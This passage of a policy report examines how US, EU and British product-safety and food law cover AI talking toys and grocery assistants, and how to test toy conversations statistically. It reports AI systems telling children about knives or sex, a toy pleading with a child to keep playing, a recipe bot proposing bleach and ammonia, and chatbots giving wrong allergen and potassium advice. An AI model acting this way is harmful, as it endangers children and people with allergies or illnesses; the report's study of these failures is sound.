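European law starts from a wider idea of health. The European Union's general law on consumer goods, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied to consumer products other than food since 13 December 2024. Where a product has its own law, as toys do, the general regulation covers what that law leaves out, according to *Regulation 2023/988/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency.

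Companies may sell only safe products, meaning those that present no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, to consumers' health and safety. The regulation's preamble refers to the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being, and asks manufacturers of connected products to consider risks to mental health, especially children's. These passages are recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the binding articles, but recitals can't create a duty on their own. They still make it difficult for a manufacturer to argue that "health" in the articles means only physical health.

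Two factors in the safety assessment are particularly relevant to AI products. One is a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", which Article 6 lists for products whose nature calls for it, according to Eduverse's *The general safety requirement and its assessment*. The other is a product's connections to other products. Cooley's *EU's General Product Safety Regulation* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that a manufacturer must consider separately downloaded software if it is meant to determine, change or complete how the product works. An oven's assessment therefore includes an app that sets its temperature, even if the buyer installs the app a year later.

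It is doubtful whether the regulation covers an app that controls no device. It defines a product as any "item" that a business supplies to consumers, whether or not the item is connected to others. "Item" is broad enough to include a program, but the definition does not mention software. The EU's 2024 product liability directive does, which suggests that European legislators name software when they intend to cover it. The supermarket's recipe assistant is therefore in much the same uncertain legal position in the EU as in the United States, but a recipe assistant built into an oven is not.

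### The new EU toy law

Under recital 16 of the European Union's Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), manufacturers should, where appropriate, consider "any risk posed to mental health" when they assess the safety of a connected toy. The recital also calls for "the highest standards of safety, security and privacy by design" in connected toys likely to affect children. The regulation will replace a 2009 directive and apply from 1 August 2030, according to the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter.

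The binding general safety requirement in Article 5 forbids toys that endanger anyone's "safety or health" in intended or foreseeable use, and what counts as foreseeable depends on how children behave. The law also sets particular requirements on physical and mechanical properties, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity, but none of these covers speech.

That omission was deliberate. According to recital 14, toys with AI must comply with the EU's AI Act, so the toy law should not lay down "particular safety requirements" for hazards that come from AI. This wording excludes only particular requirements. It does not move the whole subject into the AI Act, which treats harm differently, though a manufacturer might read it that way. Recital 13 explains that the general requirement exists for hazards that no particular requirement covers. Under recital 80, national authorities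 should be able to act against a toy that endangers children even if it meets every particular requirement. In exceptional cases, the European Commission may take measures against a whole category of toys.

So a European authority could probably act against a toy that threatened a child's mental health, without the dispute over jurisdiction that the CPSC would face. Authorities are also meant to take account of the precautionary principle when applying the law, which lets them respond to a plausible risk before there is full scientific proof.

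This authority may not lead to much scrutiny before sale. In the European Parliament's summary, the assessment "must cover" chemical, mechanical and electrical hazards, but it "should" take mental health into account "where appropriate". A manufacturer could write a paragraph on mental health that nobody can show to be right or wrong. Until 2030, the 2009 directive still governs toys. It has a similar general requirement on safety and health but no passage on mental health, so for now the argument depends more on the general regulation.

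### British law and the 2025 Act

Great Britain kept the older European rules when the United Kingdom left the EU, while Northern Ireland still follows most EU product law. The Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011 apply to products for play by children under 14. Under their general requirement, a toy must not jeopardise the safety or health of users or others when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Their particular requirements cover the same physical subjects as the EU's. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 cover other consumer goods and fill gaps in more specific laws. They require producers to consider a product's effect on other products and the categories of consumers at risk, particularly children. They predate smartphones and contain nothing on learning functions.

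Neither set of regulations defines health to include mental health. Part II of the older Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows ministers to prohibit the supply of unsafe goods, meaning goods that carry more than a minimal risk of death or personal injury. The Act defines personal injury to include "any other impairment of a person's physical or mental condition". The wording of British consumer-safety law therefore covers mental harm more clearly than the American statute does. The harm must still be an impairment, and a child who hears something unsuitable but soon forgets it has not suffered one.

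The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers broad power to replace this patchwork. They may make regulations to reduce the risks that products present, and a product presents a risk if it could endanger people's health or safety when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. The regulations can impose requirements on manufacturers, importers and online marketplaces, and can follow EU law or depart from it. The Act itself sets no rules for toys, so it changes nothing for toy makers until ministers make regulations.

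The 2025 Act defines a "product" as a tangible item that results from a method of production. Ministers can presumably regulate the software inside a toy bear as part of the bear, but a recipe assistant on a customer's phone is not tangible, so a rule for it would need another legal basis.

### Four outputs under three systems

The table illustrates the differences with four failures of one imaginary toy, a connected bear for children aged three and up. It assumes that the bear is on sale today.

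| What happens | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery overheats | Covered by the CPSC's power over physical hazards and by the toy standard | Covered by the particular and general requirements of toy law | Covered by the 2011 toy regulations |
| The bear tells a child where the knives are | Outside the CPSC's powers on Feldman's apparent reading; inside them if speech is part of the toy's operation | Probably covered by the general requirement, as a risk to safety | Probably covered by the general requirement, as a risk to safety |
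| The bear talks about sex | Outside the CPSC's powers; the FTC can act if the seller advertised the bear as suitable for children | Arguable, as a risk to mental health | Arguable, if the talk could impair a child's mental condition |
| The bear discourages a child from leaving | Outside the CPSC's powers; the FTC can act on deceptive claims, less easily on emotional pressure | Arguable, with little evidence of harm | Arguable, with little evidence of harm |

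The first row would be the same if software had caused the fault. If an update changed how the bear charges and the battery then overheated, the burn would still come from heat in the toy, so even Feldman's narrowest wording would cover it. The difficulty under American law arises when an injury depends on how a child understands the toy's words, whether those words come from a foundation model or a recording.

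The bear's reply about where to find knives is a weaker case for action than its explanation about matches, because the child may already know where the knives are and the toy has no information about where the family keeps them. An authority in any of the three systems would have to show that the reply added to a danger already present in the home. That is easier to show if the bear also encourages the child to fetch a knife, or if the child is too young to have thought of doing so.

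When a toy talks about sex with children, US advertising law may bring the quickest result, though it sounds least suited to the problem. A European or British safety authority would have to judge how such conversations affect a young child's mental health, with few studies to draw on. The FTC would need the advertisement and a recording of the toy. However, its case would be about a broken promise to parents, so a seller could respond by changing the label to "ages 14 and up" without changing the toy.

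The bear that pleads with a child to stay is the hardest case to classify. Any single plea is trivial, and if the pleas do harm, they do it over months, as the child plays less with other children or finds it harder to stop playing with the bear. Safety authorities have experience with slow harms such as lead poisoning, which also happens without an accident. But for lead they had blood tests and decades of research linking dose to effect. Nobody has yet worked out what would count as a dose of a toy's pleas.

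## Food law and AI that gives recipes, shopping or allergen advice

General consumer-safety law is hard to apply to a supermarket's recipe assistant because the assistant has no physical form. Food law is mostly about things people eat, though it seems a closer match for an assistant that a food business runs and that discusses almost nothing but food. Food law regulates quite strictly what a seller states about a particular food, but it hardly covers general advice about cooking and eating.

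### What food law regulates

In the United States the main statute is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces for most foods other than meat and poultry. Companies may not sell food that is adulterated (roughly, contaminated or unfit) or misbranded. A food is misbranded if its labelling is "false or misleading in any particular" or if the label omits a major allergen that the food contains. The nine major allergens are milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat, soybeans and sesame.

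Since 2011 the FDA has been able to order a recall when a food is probably adulterated, or probably has an undeclared allergen, and is likely to cause serious illness or death. It must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily, and companies nearly always do. The FDA issued its first recall order only in 2018, for kratom products contaminated with salmonella.

Two European Union laws cover this subject. Regulation 178/2002, the General Food Law, forbids businesses to sell unsafe food and makes each business responsible for the stage of the supply chain it controls. A business that has reason to believe it sold unsafe food must withdraw it and, if necessary, recall it, without waiting for an order. Regulation 1169/2011 governs information about food and lists 14 allergens. Online sellers of packaged food must provide almost everything on the label, including the allergens,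 before the customer completes the purchase. Sellers of unpackaged food, such as a curry ordered through an app, must provide the allergen information.

Great Britain kept versions of both regulations, and the Food Safety Act 1990 adds criminal offences for selling or describing food falsely. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) makes policy in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, while local councils do most of the inspecting. FSA guidance encourages cafés and restaurants to put allergen information in writing, including for online sales, according to Asian Trader's *Food safety watchdog issues updated allergen guidance for food to go operators*. Even without AI, practice falls well short of the rules. In FSA research, only 36% of adults with a food hypersensitivity reported receiving information that covered all 14 allergens.

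Food law also restricts claims about what a food does for the body. In the EU, sellers may use only authorised health claims. In the United States, a food can legally become an unapproved drug if its seller claims that it treats a disease. A shop's AI assistant that told a customer a turmeric tea eases arthritis could therefore put the shop in breach even if no one fell ill. The rules for infant formula are stricter still. The EU bans shops from using discounts or other promotions to sell it, so an assistant that steered parents to a formula on special offer could break the law even if what it said was true.

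Food law usually doesn't cover advice, because its duties apply to food or to businesses that handle it, and neither a cookbook author nor the company behind a general-purpose chatbot sells food. It can cover advice from a food seller, because Regulation 1169/2011 defines food information to include information provided through "modern technology tools or verbal communication". A supermarket chatbot's answer about a product on sale therefore counts as food information, just as a shop assistant's would.

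### From leftovers to full grocery carts

The best-known failure of a food chatbot came from PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), which the New Zealand supermarket chain introduced in June 2023 to write recipes for customers' leftovers. When the political commentator Liam Hehir entered water, bleach and ammonia, it suggested an "aromatic water mix", the NZ Herald reported. The press often described the result as chlorine gas, but bleach and ammonia mainly release chloramines, which are also toxic.

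Newshub (2023) reported that the website's disclaimer required users to be over 18, stated that no human reviewed the recipes and did not guarantee that they were "suitable for consumption". Hehir thought the tool should have had some protection, but said "you'd have to be a real idiot" to follow the recipe. The chain promised to "keep fine-tuning" the tool and retired it in March 2025, after it had produced about 88,300 unique recipes.

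The Meal-bot used only the ingredients that users entered, so it could suggest a poisonous recipe only if a user entered something poisonous. A fixed list of edible ingredients would have prevented this. Allergen mistakes are harder to catch because a careful parent can get one by asking an ordinary question.

Cooking with a chatbot has since become normal. Google markets its assistant Gemini as something to talk to while cooking, and OpenAI has advertised ChatGPT as a "sous chef", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Rise of the chatbot cook*. EMARKETER's *Instacart's and Shipt's new AI assistants* reports that Amazon, Walmart, Kroger and other retailers have AI grocery tools. Many of these tools also do the shopping. Uber Eats' assistant, for example, turns a photographed shopping list into a filled cart, according to Axios' *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026).

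The grocery-delivery company Instacart offers its assistant to millions of American customers. In *From idea to your cart in seconds*, the company calls the margin for error "razor-thin", though it is referring to the risk of losing customers. The version it supplies to retailers filters products for diets such as gluten-free, generates recipes and fills a cart from a recipe with one tap. On a help page for the same assistant, Instacart warns that answers may be incorrect or outdated and tells shoppers always to review the product details.

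There seem to be no published cases of a current grocery assistant causing an allergic reaction. As with toys, this is only mildly reassuring, because medical records would seldom mention the app. The visible failures have been less serious. TechRadar's *Just Eat's AI food photos are a disaster* describes an AI-made picture on the British delivery platform that put bacon and eggs in a glass of cola. That picture would deceive nobody, but a believable picture of a curry that left out its cashews would be more dangerous. Rules on misleading food information cover pictures as well as words.

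### How often the advice is wrong

*Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the delivery firm DoorDash and its partner Metis grade a grocery assistant. They used a second language model to judge whole shopping sessions and compared two methods of improving the assistant's prompts. On 238 test sessions, the assistant passed the safety and compliance check 88% of the time with the better method and 76% with the other. A session fails if anything in it is unsafe, inaccurate or against company policy, so the better method's 12% failure rate is not the rate of dangerous answers.

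In the published scoring rubric, safety and compliance counts for 20 points out of 100, and honoring the customer's dietary preferences counts for four, the same as choosing the preferred brands. Missing an item the customer needed fails the whole session, but missing a dietary preference doesn't. A serious allergy error might fail the safety check, but the rubric has no separate test for allergies.

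*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, suggests how allergy errors could arise. It gave ten models 169 cases drawn from real shopping requests in 17 retail sectors, along with records of the products on offer. The models passed 60% to 100% of the safety checks, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scoring highest and a small open-weight model lowest. Some scores varied widely between repeat runs, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

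In most failures on the basic requirements, models either made claims about products that the records did not support or presented a listed attribute as a guarantee that the product suited the particular shopper. The test was not specific to food, but a grocery app could make the second error by assuring the parent of a child with a nut allergy that a product is safe because its record does not mention nuts.

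There is less direct evidence on food allergies, and it is older. *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which Niszczota and Rybicka asked ChatGPT to plan diets for people with food allergies. ChatGPT excluded the allergens in most cases but put almond milk in a nut-free diet. In *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling*, a November 2026 study of skin allergies, GPT-4 sometimes recommended products containing the substance the patient had to avoid. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model with access to current product data would probably do better.

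The nutrient figures in chatbots' meal plans have been less reliable than the ingredients. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* (2026) tested four chatbots on 50 descriptions of dialysis patients, who must limit their potassium because too much can stop the heart. ChatGPT's potassium figure was within 10% of the reference value in 40% of plans, and Gemini's was in 8%. All four chatbots tended to underestimate potassium, so a patient who trusted their figures could eat too much of it.

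An audit in BMJ Open found a higher failure rate, judging 49.6% of chatbot answers on health topics problematic, HealthDay (2026) reports. That rate doesn't measure ordinary advice. The researchers worded their questions to push chatbots towards bad advice, nutrition was one of five topics, and the models dated from February 2025, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

*In the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini broadly agreed with official Greek advice on five breastfeeding questions, but ten answers are too few to reveal a rare error. There seems to be no published error rate for the questions where one mistake does the most harm, such as how much water to mix with formula powder or whether a baby under one may have honey.

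Recipe generators can also mishandle ingredients, which matters to anyone avoiding one. All the language models tested in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) struggled to use the ingredients in their instructions, and some used fewer than 20% of them properly when asked for a cultural variation of a dish. Several were older open models, but an app that screens only the customer's list of ingredients could still miss whatever the model adds, so it should screen the finished recipe too.

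### A granola bar with almonds in it

Suppose a parent asks a grocery app whether a granola bar is nut-free. The app says yes, but the label lists almonds, and the child has a reaction. The shop's record may predate a recipe change, or the model may have used the entry for another flavor or treated an empty allergen field as meaning no allergens. The meaning of "nut-free" also varies by country. American law counts pine nuts as tree nuts, but they are not among the EU's 14 allergens.

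In the United States, the FDA has no obvious power to act. The package lists the almonds, so the bar has no undeclared allergen and the recall power does not apply. Recalling the bars would not fix the problem anyway, because the fault is in the app.

The FDA could argue that the app's answer is part of the bar's labelling, which the Act defines to include written, printed or graphic matter "accompanying" a product. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that pamphlets could accompany a product even though the seller had shipped them separately, because they explained its use. A typed answer on a shop's order page also explains the product, and does so at the moment of sale. But a chatbot writes its answer for one customer, and a spoken answer is not written matter, so the FDA could well lose. The FTC has an easier case because its statute specifically bans false advertisements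 for food, and a long-standing agreement gives it the lead on food advertising while the FDA leads on labelling.

European law covers the answer much more clearly, because the answer is food information and must be accurate. The General Food Law separately forbids sellers to mislead consumers through information in any medium. The shop's defense looks weak if it relies on the correct ingredients having been on the package and the product page. In 2015 the EU Court of Justice held that an accurate ingredient list may not be enough to correct a false impression. That case concerned a Teekanne fruit tea whose box showed raspberries and vanilla although the tea contained neither.

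In Britain the information rules are much the same, and a council could also consider prosecuting the shop for falsely describing food. The shop would have a defense if it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, but it could struggle to show this if nobody can explain why the model answered as it did. European and British law already requires online grocers to give customers each packaged product's allergen information, so the shop could have made the app safer by displaying that text word for word. It would need a good reason for letting a model paraphrase the text instead.

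### When the app invents a recipe or fills the basket

The same app could hurt the child in other ways, and food law treats them differently.

| What the app does | Food-law duty it may breach | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that the bar is nut-free | EU and Britain: accurate food information. US: the ban on misbranding, if the answer is labelling | EU food authorities and British councils; in the US the FTC, more easily than the FDA |
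| Invents a recipe that is unsafe to eat | Usually none; in the EU and Britain, arguably accurate food information if the recipe concerns a product the shop sells | Mainly consumer-protection authorities |
| Puts the almond bar in the basket after a request for a nut-free one | Britain: possibly the ban on selling food that is not what the buyer demanded. Elsewhere usually none, if the bar's listing is correct | British councils; otherwise consumer-protection authorities, or the customer through a claim against the shop |

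An AI's recipe is closest to food law when it concerns a particular product. EU law requires a food's label to include instructions if people would find the food hard to use properly without them. If a supermarket's AI assistant tells a customer to cook the shop's own chicken burgers for half the time stated on the pack, it contradicts regulated information. There is no such label for a recipe that uses whatever is in the cupboard.

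When a shopping assistant puts an almond bar in the basket of a parent who asked for a nut-free one, the order page may show the bar's true name and ingredients, so the shop has disclosed everything the law requires. The British offence depends on what the buyer "demanded", which could mean the nut-free bar the parent asked for or the almond bar the parent paid for. The nut-free bar seems the better reading, since the shop invited customers to describe what they needed. Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told Axios that shoppers are "in full control" because they can edit the cart before paying. That is true, but they would have to check 40 items for almonds, which is much of the work the assistant was supposed to save them.

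### What food regulators have published

Food regulators have written mostly about AI as a tool for themselves and for food businesses. The fullest British document is *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* (2025), by the FSA's Science Council, its panel of expert advisers. The Council describes it as the FSA's first formal examination of AI in the food system. Its four case studies cover safety checks on manufactured foods, certification paperwork, signs of disease in slaughterhouses and documents at ports, and none involves consumers asking a chatbot for food advice.

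The FSA Science Council found no evidence that AI currently requires new food safety regulation, provided that humans remain accountable. That conclusion is reasonable for a slaughterhouse, where a business uses AI to meet duties it already has. The council did not examine shopping assistants, so its conclusion doesn't settle whether existing law works for them. Its warning that unexplained or unverifiable AI outputs could undermine the due diligence defense still applies to the granola bar.

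The agency's focus does not seem to have changed much since. Its presentation at a government working group on food data was about classifying hazards, extracting data for local authorities and modelling risk, according to the Food Data Transparency Partnership's *Summary of EWG meeting 23 February 2026* (2026). Food Standards Australia New Zealand (2025), which sets food standards for New Zealand, where the Meal-bot ran, has published a statement about its internal use of AI. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has urged food safety authorities to improve AI governance, training and data, as Food Safety Magazine reports. This work is useful, but it gives grocers no guidance on how accurate an allergen answer must be.

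### How much consumer-protection law adds

Consumer-protection law covers many of the statements that food law misses, because it applies to what a business tells its customers about anything it sells. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids false statements about a product's composition or risks if they are likely to affect a purchase, and it gives extra protection to foreseeably vulnerable groups. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able since April 2025 to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for unfair practices without going to court first. In the United States, the FTC has already acted against a grocery app, though not over food safety. Instacart denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $60 million in refunds over allegations that it falsely advertised free delivery and hid service fees, Fortune (2025) reports.

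In these cases, a prominent disclaimer telling users to check the package would help the company, because American deception law depends on how a reasonable consumer would understand a statement, and parents of allergic children learn to read every label. The disclaimer should help less if the company also advertises dietary filtering, because that feature invites users to rely on the app.

Free-standing chatbots leave a larger gap. If ChatGPT wrongly tells someone that honey is fine for a six-month-old, no one has sold any honey, so there is no seller to hold responsible under food law. A consumer authority could act on false advertising of the chatbot, but it would struggle to treat one wrong answer as a deceptive sales practice. The distinction between chatbots and shops is also becoming less clear. According to EMARKETER, the delivery company Shipt lets customers buy groceries inside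 ChatGPT and Claude. Liability law determines which company is then responsible for a false statement.

Consumer law also mostly works after the fact, once somebody has noticed the bad answer and kept a copy. Food law has a better model for prevention. EU and British food businesses must identify the hazards in their own operations and set controls at the points where a mistake would be dangerous, and American food manufacturers have a similar duty that expressly covers allergens. Regulators could ask online grocers to treat allergen answers as one of those points. Grocers would then test the assistant on a fixed set of products with known labels, record the error rate, and repeat the test whenever the model or the product data changes. The FSA Science Council has recommended test standards and an industry code of practice for AI in food safety, and either could cover consumer assistants.

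## Testing and certifying a talking toy before sale

Toy companies must test their products before selling them, which nobody yet requires for grocery assistants. For a talking toy, this duty helps only if some of the tests cover what it says, and in the United States none do. In the European Union, an outside examiner probably has to assess such a toy, but there is no agreed method for doing so.

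### What the American certificate covers

Under a process set by Congress, a revision of ASTM F963, the mandatory toy standard, becomes law 180 days after ASTM notifies the CPSC, unless the agency finds that it does not improve safety. The current version, F963-23, became mandatory this way in 2024. CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) also updated the agency's criteria for accepting test laboratories. A section on speech would need both a revised standard and updated laboratory criteria, since a new rule is of little use until laboratories can qualify to test for it.

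The scope of ASTM's *Standard Consumer Safety Specification for Toy Safety* leaves room for a section on what toys say. The standard deals with hazards that the public may not readily recognise, in normal use or after foreseeable abuse. Its age limits partly reflect children's expected mental ability to cope with a hazard. It excludes hazards that are an obvious part of a toy's function, such as falling off a riding toy, but a parent reading the box can't know that a talking bear might explain how to strike a match. However, ASTM does not claim to cover every conceivable hazard, and it has written no requirement for what a toy says.

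A laboratory runs the same physical checks on an AI teddy bear as on a musical one. The Children's Product Certificate, described in CPSC's *Toy Safety*, lists the rules that apply to the toy, the laboratory that tested it, and the dates and places of manufacture and testing. It has no entry for the foundation model, the prompt or the software version.

Since 8 July 2026, importers have had to file certificate data electronically before their goods enter the country. Feldman told the industry that this would help the agency target high-risk products and that it created no new testing duties. The CPSC is also revoking the accreditation of Chinese laboratories that falsify test reports. Both measures should make certificates more reliable, but the certificates still don't cover what a toy says. The Toy Association, the American trade group, states that toys must comply with over 100 standards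 and tests for physical safety. That is accurate, but a parent could easily assume that the tests also cover conversation.

### Work on AI standards so far

ASTM (2025) announced that it had added advice on AI to F3463, its guide for connected consumer products. Travis Norton, an ASTM member, said that companies should assess the safety of products that use AI before selling them. F3463 is separate from F963, the toy standard, and no law requires toy makers to follow it. ASTM's *Playing It Safe*, a podcast about the toy standard, treated requirements for AI as an open question. ASTM's *Subcommittee F15.22 on Toy Safety* lists seven proposed revisions of F963 only by number, and ASTM does not seem to have published a draft of an AI section.

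Feldman, who wants industry standards on AI to stay within his reading of the law, named ASTM's F963 committee as a partner. A section on replies that lead a child to matches or button batteries might fit that reading if he accepted that talking is part of a toy's operation, but a section on sexual talk would not. ASTM is a private body and could still write one. The CPSC would then have to decide whether improving a toy's conversation makes the toy safer.

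The Toy Association is developing voluntary AI guidelines with its members and outside lawyers, according to the Canadian Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026). BBB National Programs, which runs industry self-regulation schemes, has published a matrix of the risks that generative AI poses to children. A working group that included toy companies spent 15 months on it, mainly to help firms apply existing guidelines on advertising and privacy. The matrix doesn't include a test or a pass mark, but a laboratory could use it to decide which subjects to test.

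In the United States, the closest thing to a pre-sale check on a toy's AI may now be a retailer's private rule. According to Giella, Amazon told PIRG that brands need its approval before selling AI toys and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. By December 2026, Amazon had removed at least eight companies' toys, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Fairplay's program director said it was unclear how Amazon would approve AI toys in future. Until Amazon publishes its requirements, outsiders cannot judge whether they include a test of how a toy converses.

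### Two routes to the European market

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), every manufacturer must carry out a safety assessment before selling a toy. Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport*, requires the manufacturer to analyse the toy's hazards and children's exposure to them, and to show that the toy meets both the particular requirements and the general requirement on health and safety.

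For a toy that also falls under the EU's AI Act, the assessment must take account of "the particular vulnerabilities of children" who use the toy as intended. This requirement is in a binding article, so it carries more weight than the recital about mental health. It mentions only intended use, but the general requirement also covers foreseeable use. Children foreseeably tease and provoke toys, so a manufacturer who assessed only polite questions would not have done enough.

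Article 26 then requires the manufacturer to follow one of two procedures. Under internal production control, the manufacturer checks its own design and production and keeps the documents, without involving an outside body. Under EU-type examination, a notified body examines the design and issues a certificate for that type of toy, and the manufacturer must ensure that every toy it produces matches that type. Type examination is compulsory if no harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements, if the manufacturer has not fully applied the existing standards, if the relevant standard carries an official restriction, or if the manufacturer considers that the toy's nature calls for outside verification.

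### Which route a conversational toy must take

Article 26 allows internal control only if harmonised standards cover "all relevant safety requirements for the toy identified in the safety assessment". If the assessment finds that a talking bear's replies could endanger a child, the general safety requirement becomes relevant, and the manufacturer must submit the bear to a notified body because no harmonised standard covers conversation.

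Recital 69 supports a more lenient answer. It describes internal control as adequate where standards cover all the "particular" safety requirements, and the regulation deliberately contains none for AI. On this view, the manufacturer of a talking bear with good seams and a secure battery could skip the notified body, whatever the bear said. The stricter view would also seem to send every toy to a notified body, since the general requirement applies to all toys and no standard can cover every possible hazard.

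The stricter view is nevertheless better because the article, unlike the recital, is binding. The stricter view would not send every toy to a notified body, because the article applies only to hazards identified in the assessment. A plain stuffed bear has no hazards beyond those the standards cover, so it stays under internal control.

This arrangement is weak because the manufacturer writes the assessment. A company that records the risk of bad replies must pay for an examination, but it can certify the toy itself if it leaves conversation out. National authorities can later demand the documents and challenge them. After PIRG's findings, a company would struggle to defend an assessment that ignored speech, but children would already have the toys by then.

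A notified body assessing a talking bear would have to devise its own test. The regulation requires notified bodies to have experienced staff and reproducible procedures, and to refuse a certificate to a toy that fails the general requirement. Two bodies that asked the bear different questions could reach opposite conclusions. But notified bodies must tell each other about negative results for similar toys and take part in a coordination group, so they could agree on a method before a standard exists. If work on a standard stalls, the European Commission can also issue common specifications, which have much the same legal effect as a standard.

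The bear may also need an outside examination under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires third-party assessment of connected toys that speak or film unless the manufacturer has applied suitable standards or certification schemes. This assessment covers the bear's defences against hackers, so an examiner could complete it without testing what the bear says. The AI Act may also require an assessment if the toy's AI is classed as high-risk.

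### The rules until 2030

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but toys must still meet Directive 2009/48/EC until 1 August 2030. The directive also requires a safety assessment of a toy's chemical, electrical and other physical hazards. It has the same two routes, and a toy must go to a notified body if no harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements.

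The argument for outside examination therefore applies to talking bears on sale today, but it is weaker than it will be in 2030 because the directive does not require manufacturers to consider children's vulnerabilities in connected toys. Great Britain's 2011 regulations keep both routes and use the term "approved body" for the outside examiner.

Type-examination certificates under the directive expire no later than 1 February 2031, according to Compliance & Risks, a regulatory information company. A speaker at a 2026 Toy Fair seminar said the European toy standards, EN 71, also need changes to fit the new regulation. That revision is an obvious opportunity to start work on standards for conversation, but most of the new legal requirements concern chemicals, so the committees will probably work on those first.

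### How many clean conversations are enough

A laboratory that agreed to test a toy's conversation, and had a clear definition of a serious failure, would still have to decide how many conversations to hold. If the toy fails in a share *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still plausible after *n* conversations without a failure is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, this is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

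The table applies the rule to 50,000 toys that each hold four conversations a day, or 200,000 conversations in total.

| Test conversations, all clean | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But a laboratory that found no failures in 3,000 conversations could not rule out 200 failures a day. A single failure during the test would also raise the number of conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000.

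Holding 30,000 ten-minute spoken conversations would take one toy 208 days without a break, or 20 toys about ten days. This is expensive for a small manufacturer but feasible, and sending typed questions to the toy's server would be much faster.

By the same formula, a 22% failure rate would remain statistically plausible after twelve bears passed a seam test. This is not a concern in practice, because the bears are nearly identical and a seam that survives the laboratory's pull is stronger than it needs to be. Conversation tests usually lack such a safety margin.

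*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a similar method for language models, which estimates how likely each test question is to draw a bad reply, even if no bad reply has yet appeared. A question that would draw one in 500 attempts is a warning, like a seam that has begun to stretch. The researchers measured how the highest of these probabilities grew across 1,000 questions and used that to forecast how high they would go across 100,000. Their forecasts were accurate for a range of undesirable behaviors, but could be sensitive to the choice of test questions. A toy laboratory would have to ask each question many times or obtain the model's internal probabilities, which a toy maker that rents access to a model may not have.

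### Why test conversations are not independent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that test conversations are drawn independently and at random from the conversations children will have. Real tests fall well short of this, mostly in ways that make a toy look safer than it is.

Laboratories would naturally write a limited number of scripts and run each one many times. Suppose a laboratory runs 300 scripts 100 times each, for 30,000 conversations, and finds no failures. If the outcome depended entirely on the script, the laboratory would have only 300 independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 100. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same script, the standard correction gives the equivalent of about 600 independent conversations and a limit of about 1 in 200. The laboratory can't measure the correlation from a test with no failures, because it has none to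 compare.

In *If My Toy Could Talk*, children often based their next question on the toy's last answer. After one toy said it was not stronger than Bowser, a video-game villain, the child asked whether it was stronger than Bowser. Another child answered a toy's offer of a game called "Fly with Me" by telling it to fly. One odd reply can therefore take the rest of a conversation in a direction that testers did not plan for. This is a good reason to count whole conversations rather than single replies, since ten bad replies in a row may all result from one odd reply.

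*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that a forecast can also fail when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. For a toy, that could be a child with a lisp, two siblings shouting at once, or a song that becomes popular after the test. The paper proposes training models so that small tests predict their worst failures better, but only companies that train models could easily do this. Its experiment with a language model was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret.

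Failures in the field would also be correlated. If all 50,000 toys run on the same model with the same prompt, a new playground joke that makes one toy fail will make the others fail too. An average of 20 failures a day could then mean 29 days with none and 600 on the day the joke spreads.

### What a workable test would contain

Several research groups have published tests for models or apps that children use. None is a toy standard, but together they cover most of what one would need.

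The laboratory should test the finished toy and not just the model inside it. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, put 500 questions that a child of 7 to 11 might ask to 13 models and scored the answers from 1 to 5. When nothing indicated that a child was asking, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. When an instruction gave the child's age range, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. The instruction added 1.67 points on average, far more than the gap between the best and worst models when it was absent. Another language model scored the answers on criteria about children, so answers written with no indication that a child was asking were bound to lose points. Even so, the toy maker's prompt clearly matters a great deal.

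American rules let toy makers rely on a supplier's test results for some components, such as paint. Relying on a supplier's results would not work for a foundation model, because the same model can perform well with one prompt and badly with another. The test record should therefore list the model version, the prompt, the filters and the temperature setting. A toy that lets its owner choose between models, as Kumma does, would need separate test results for each model.

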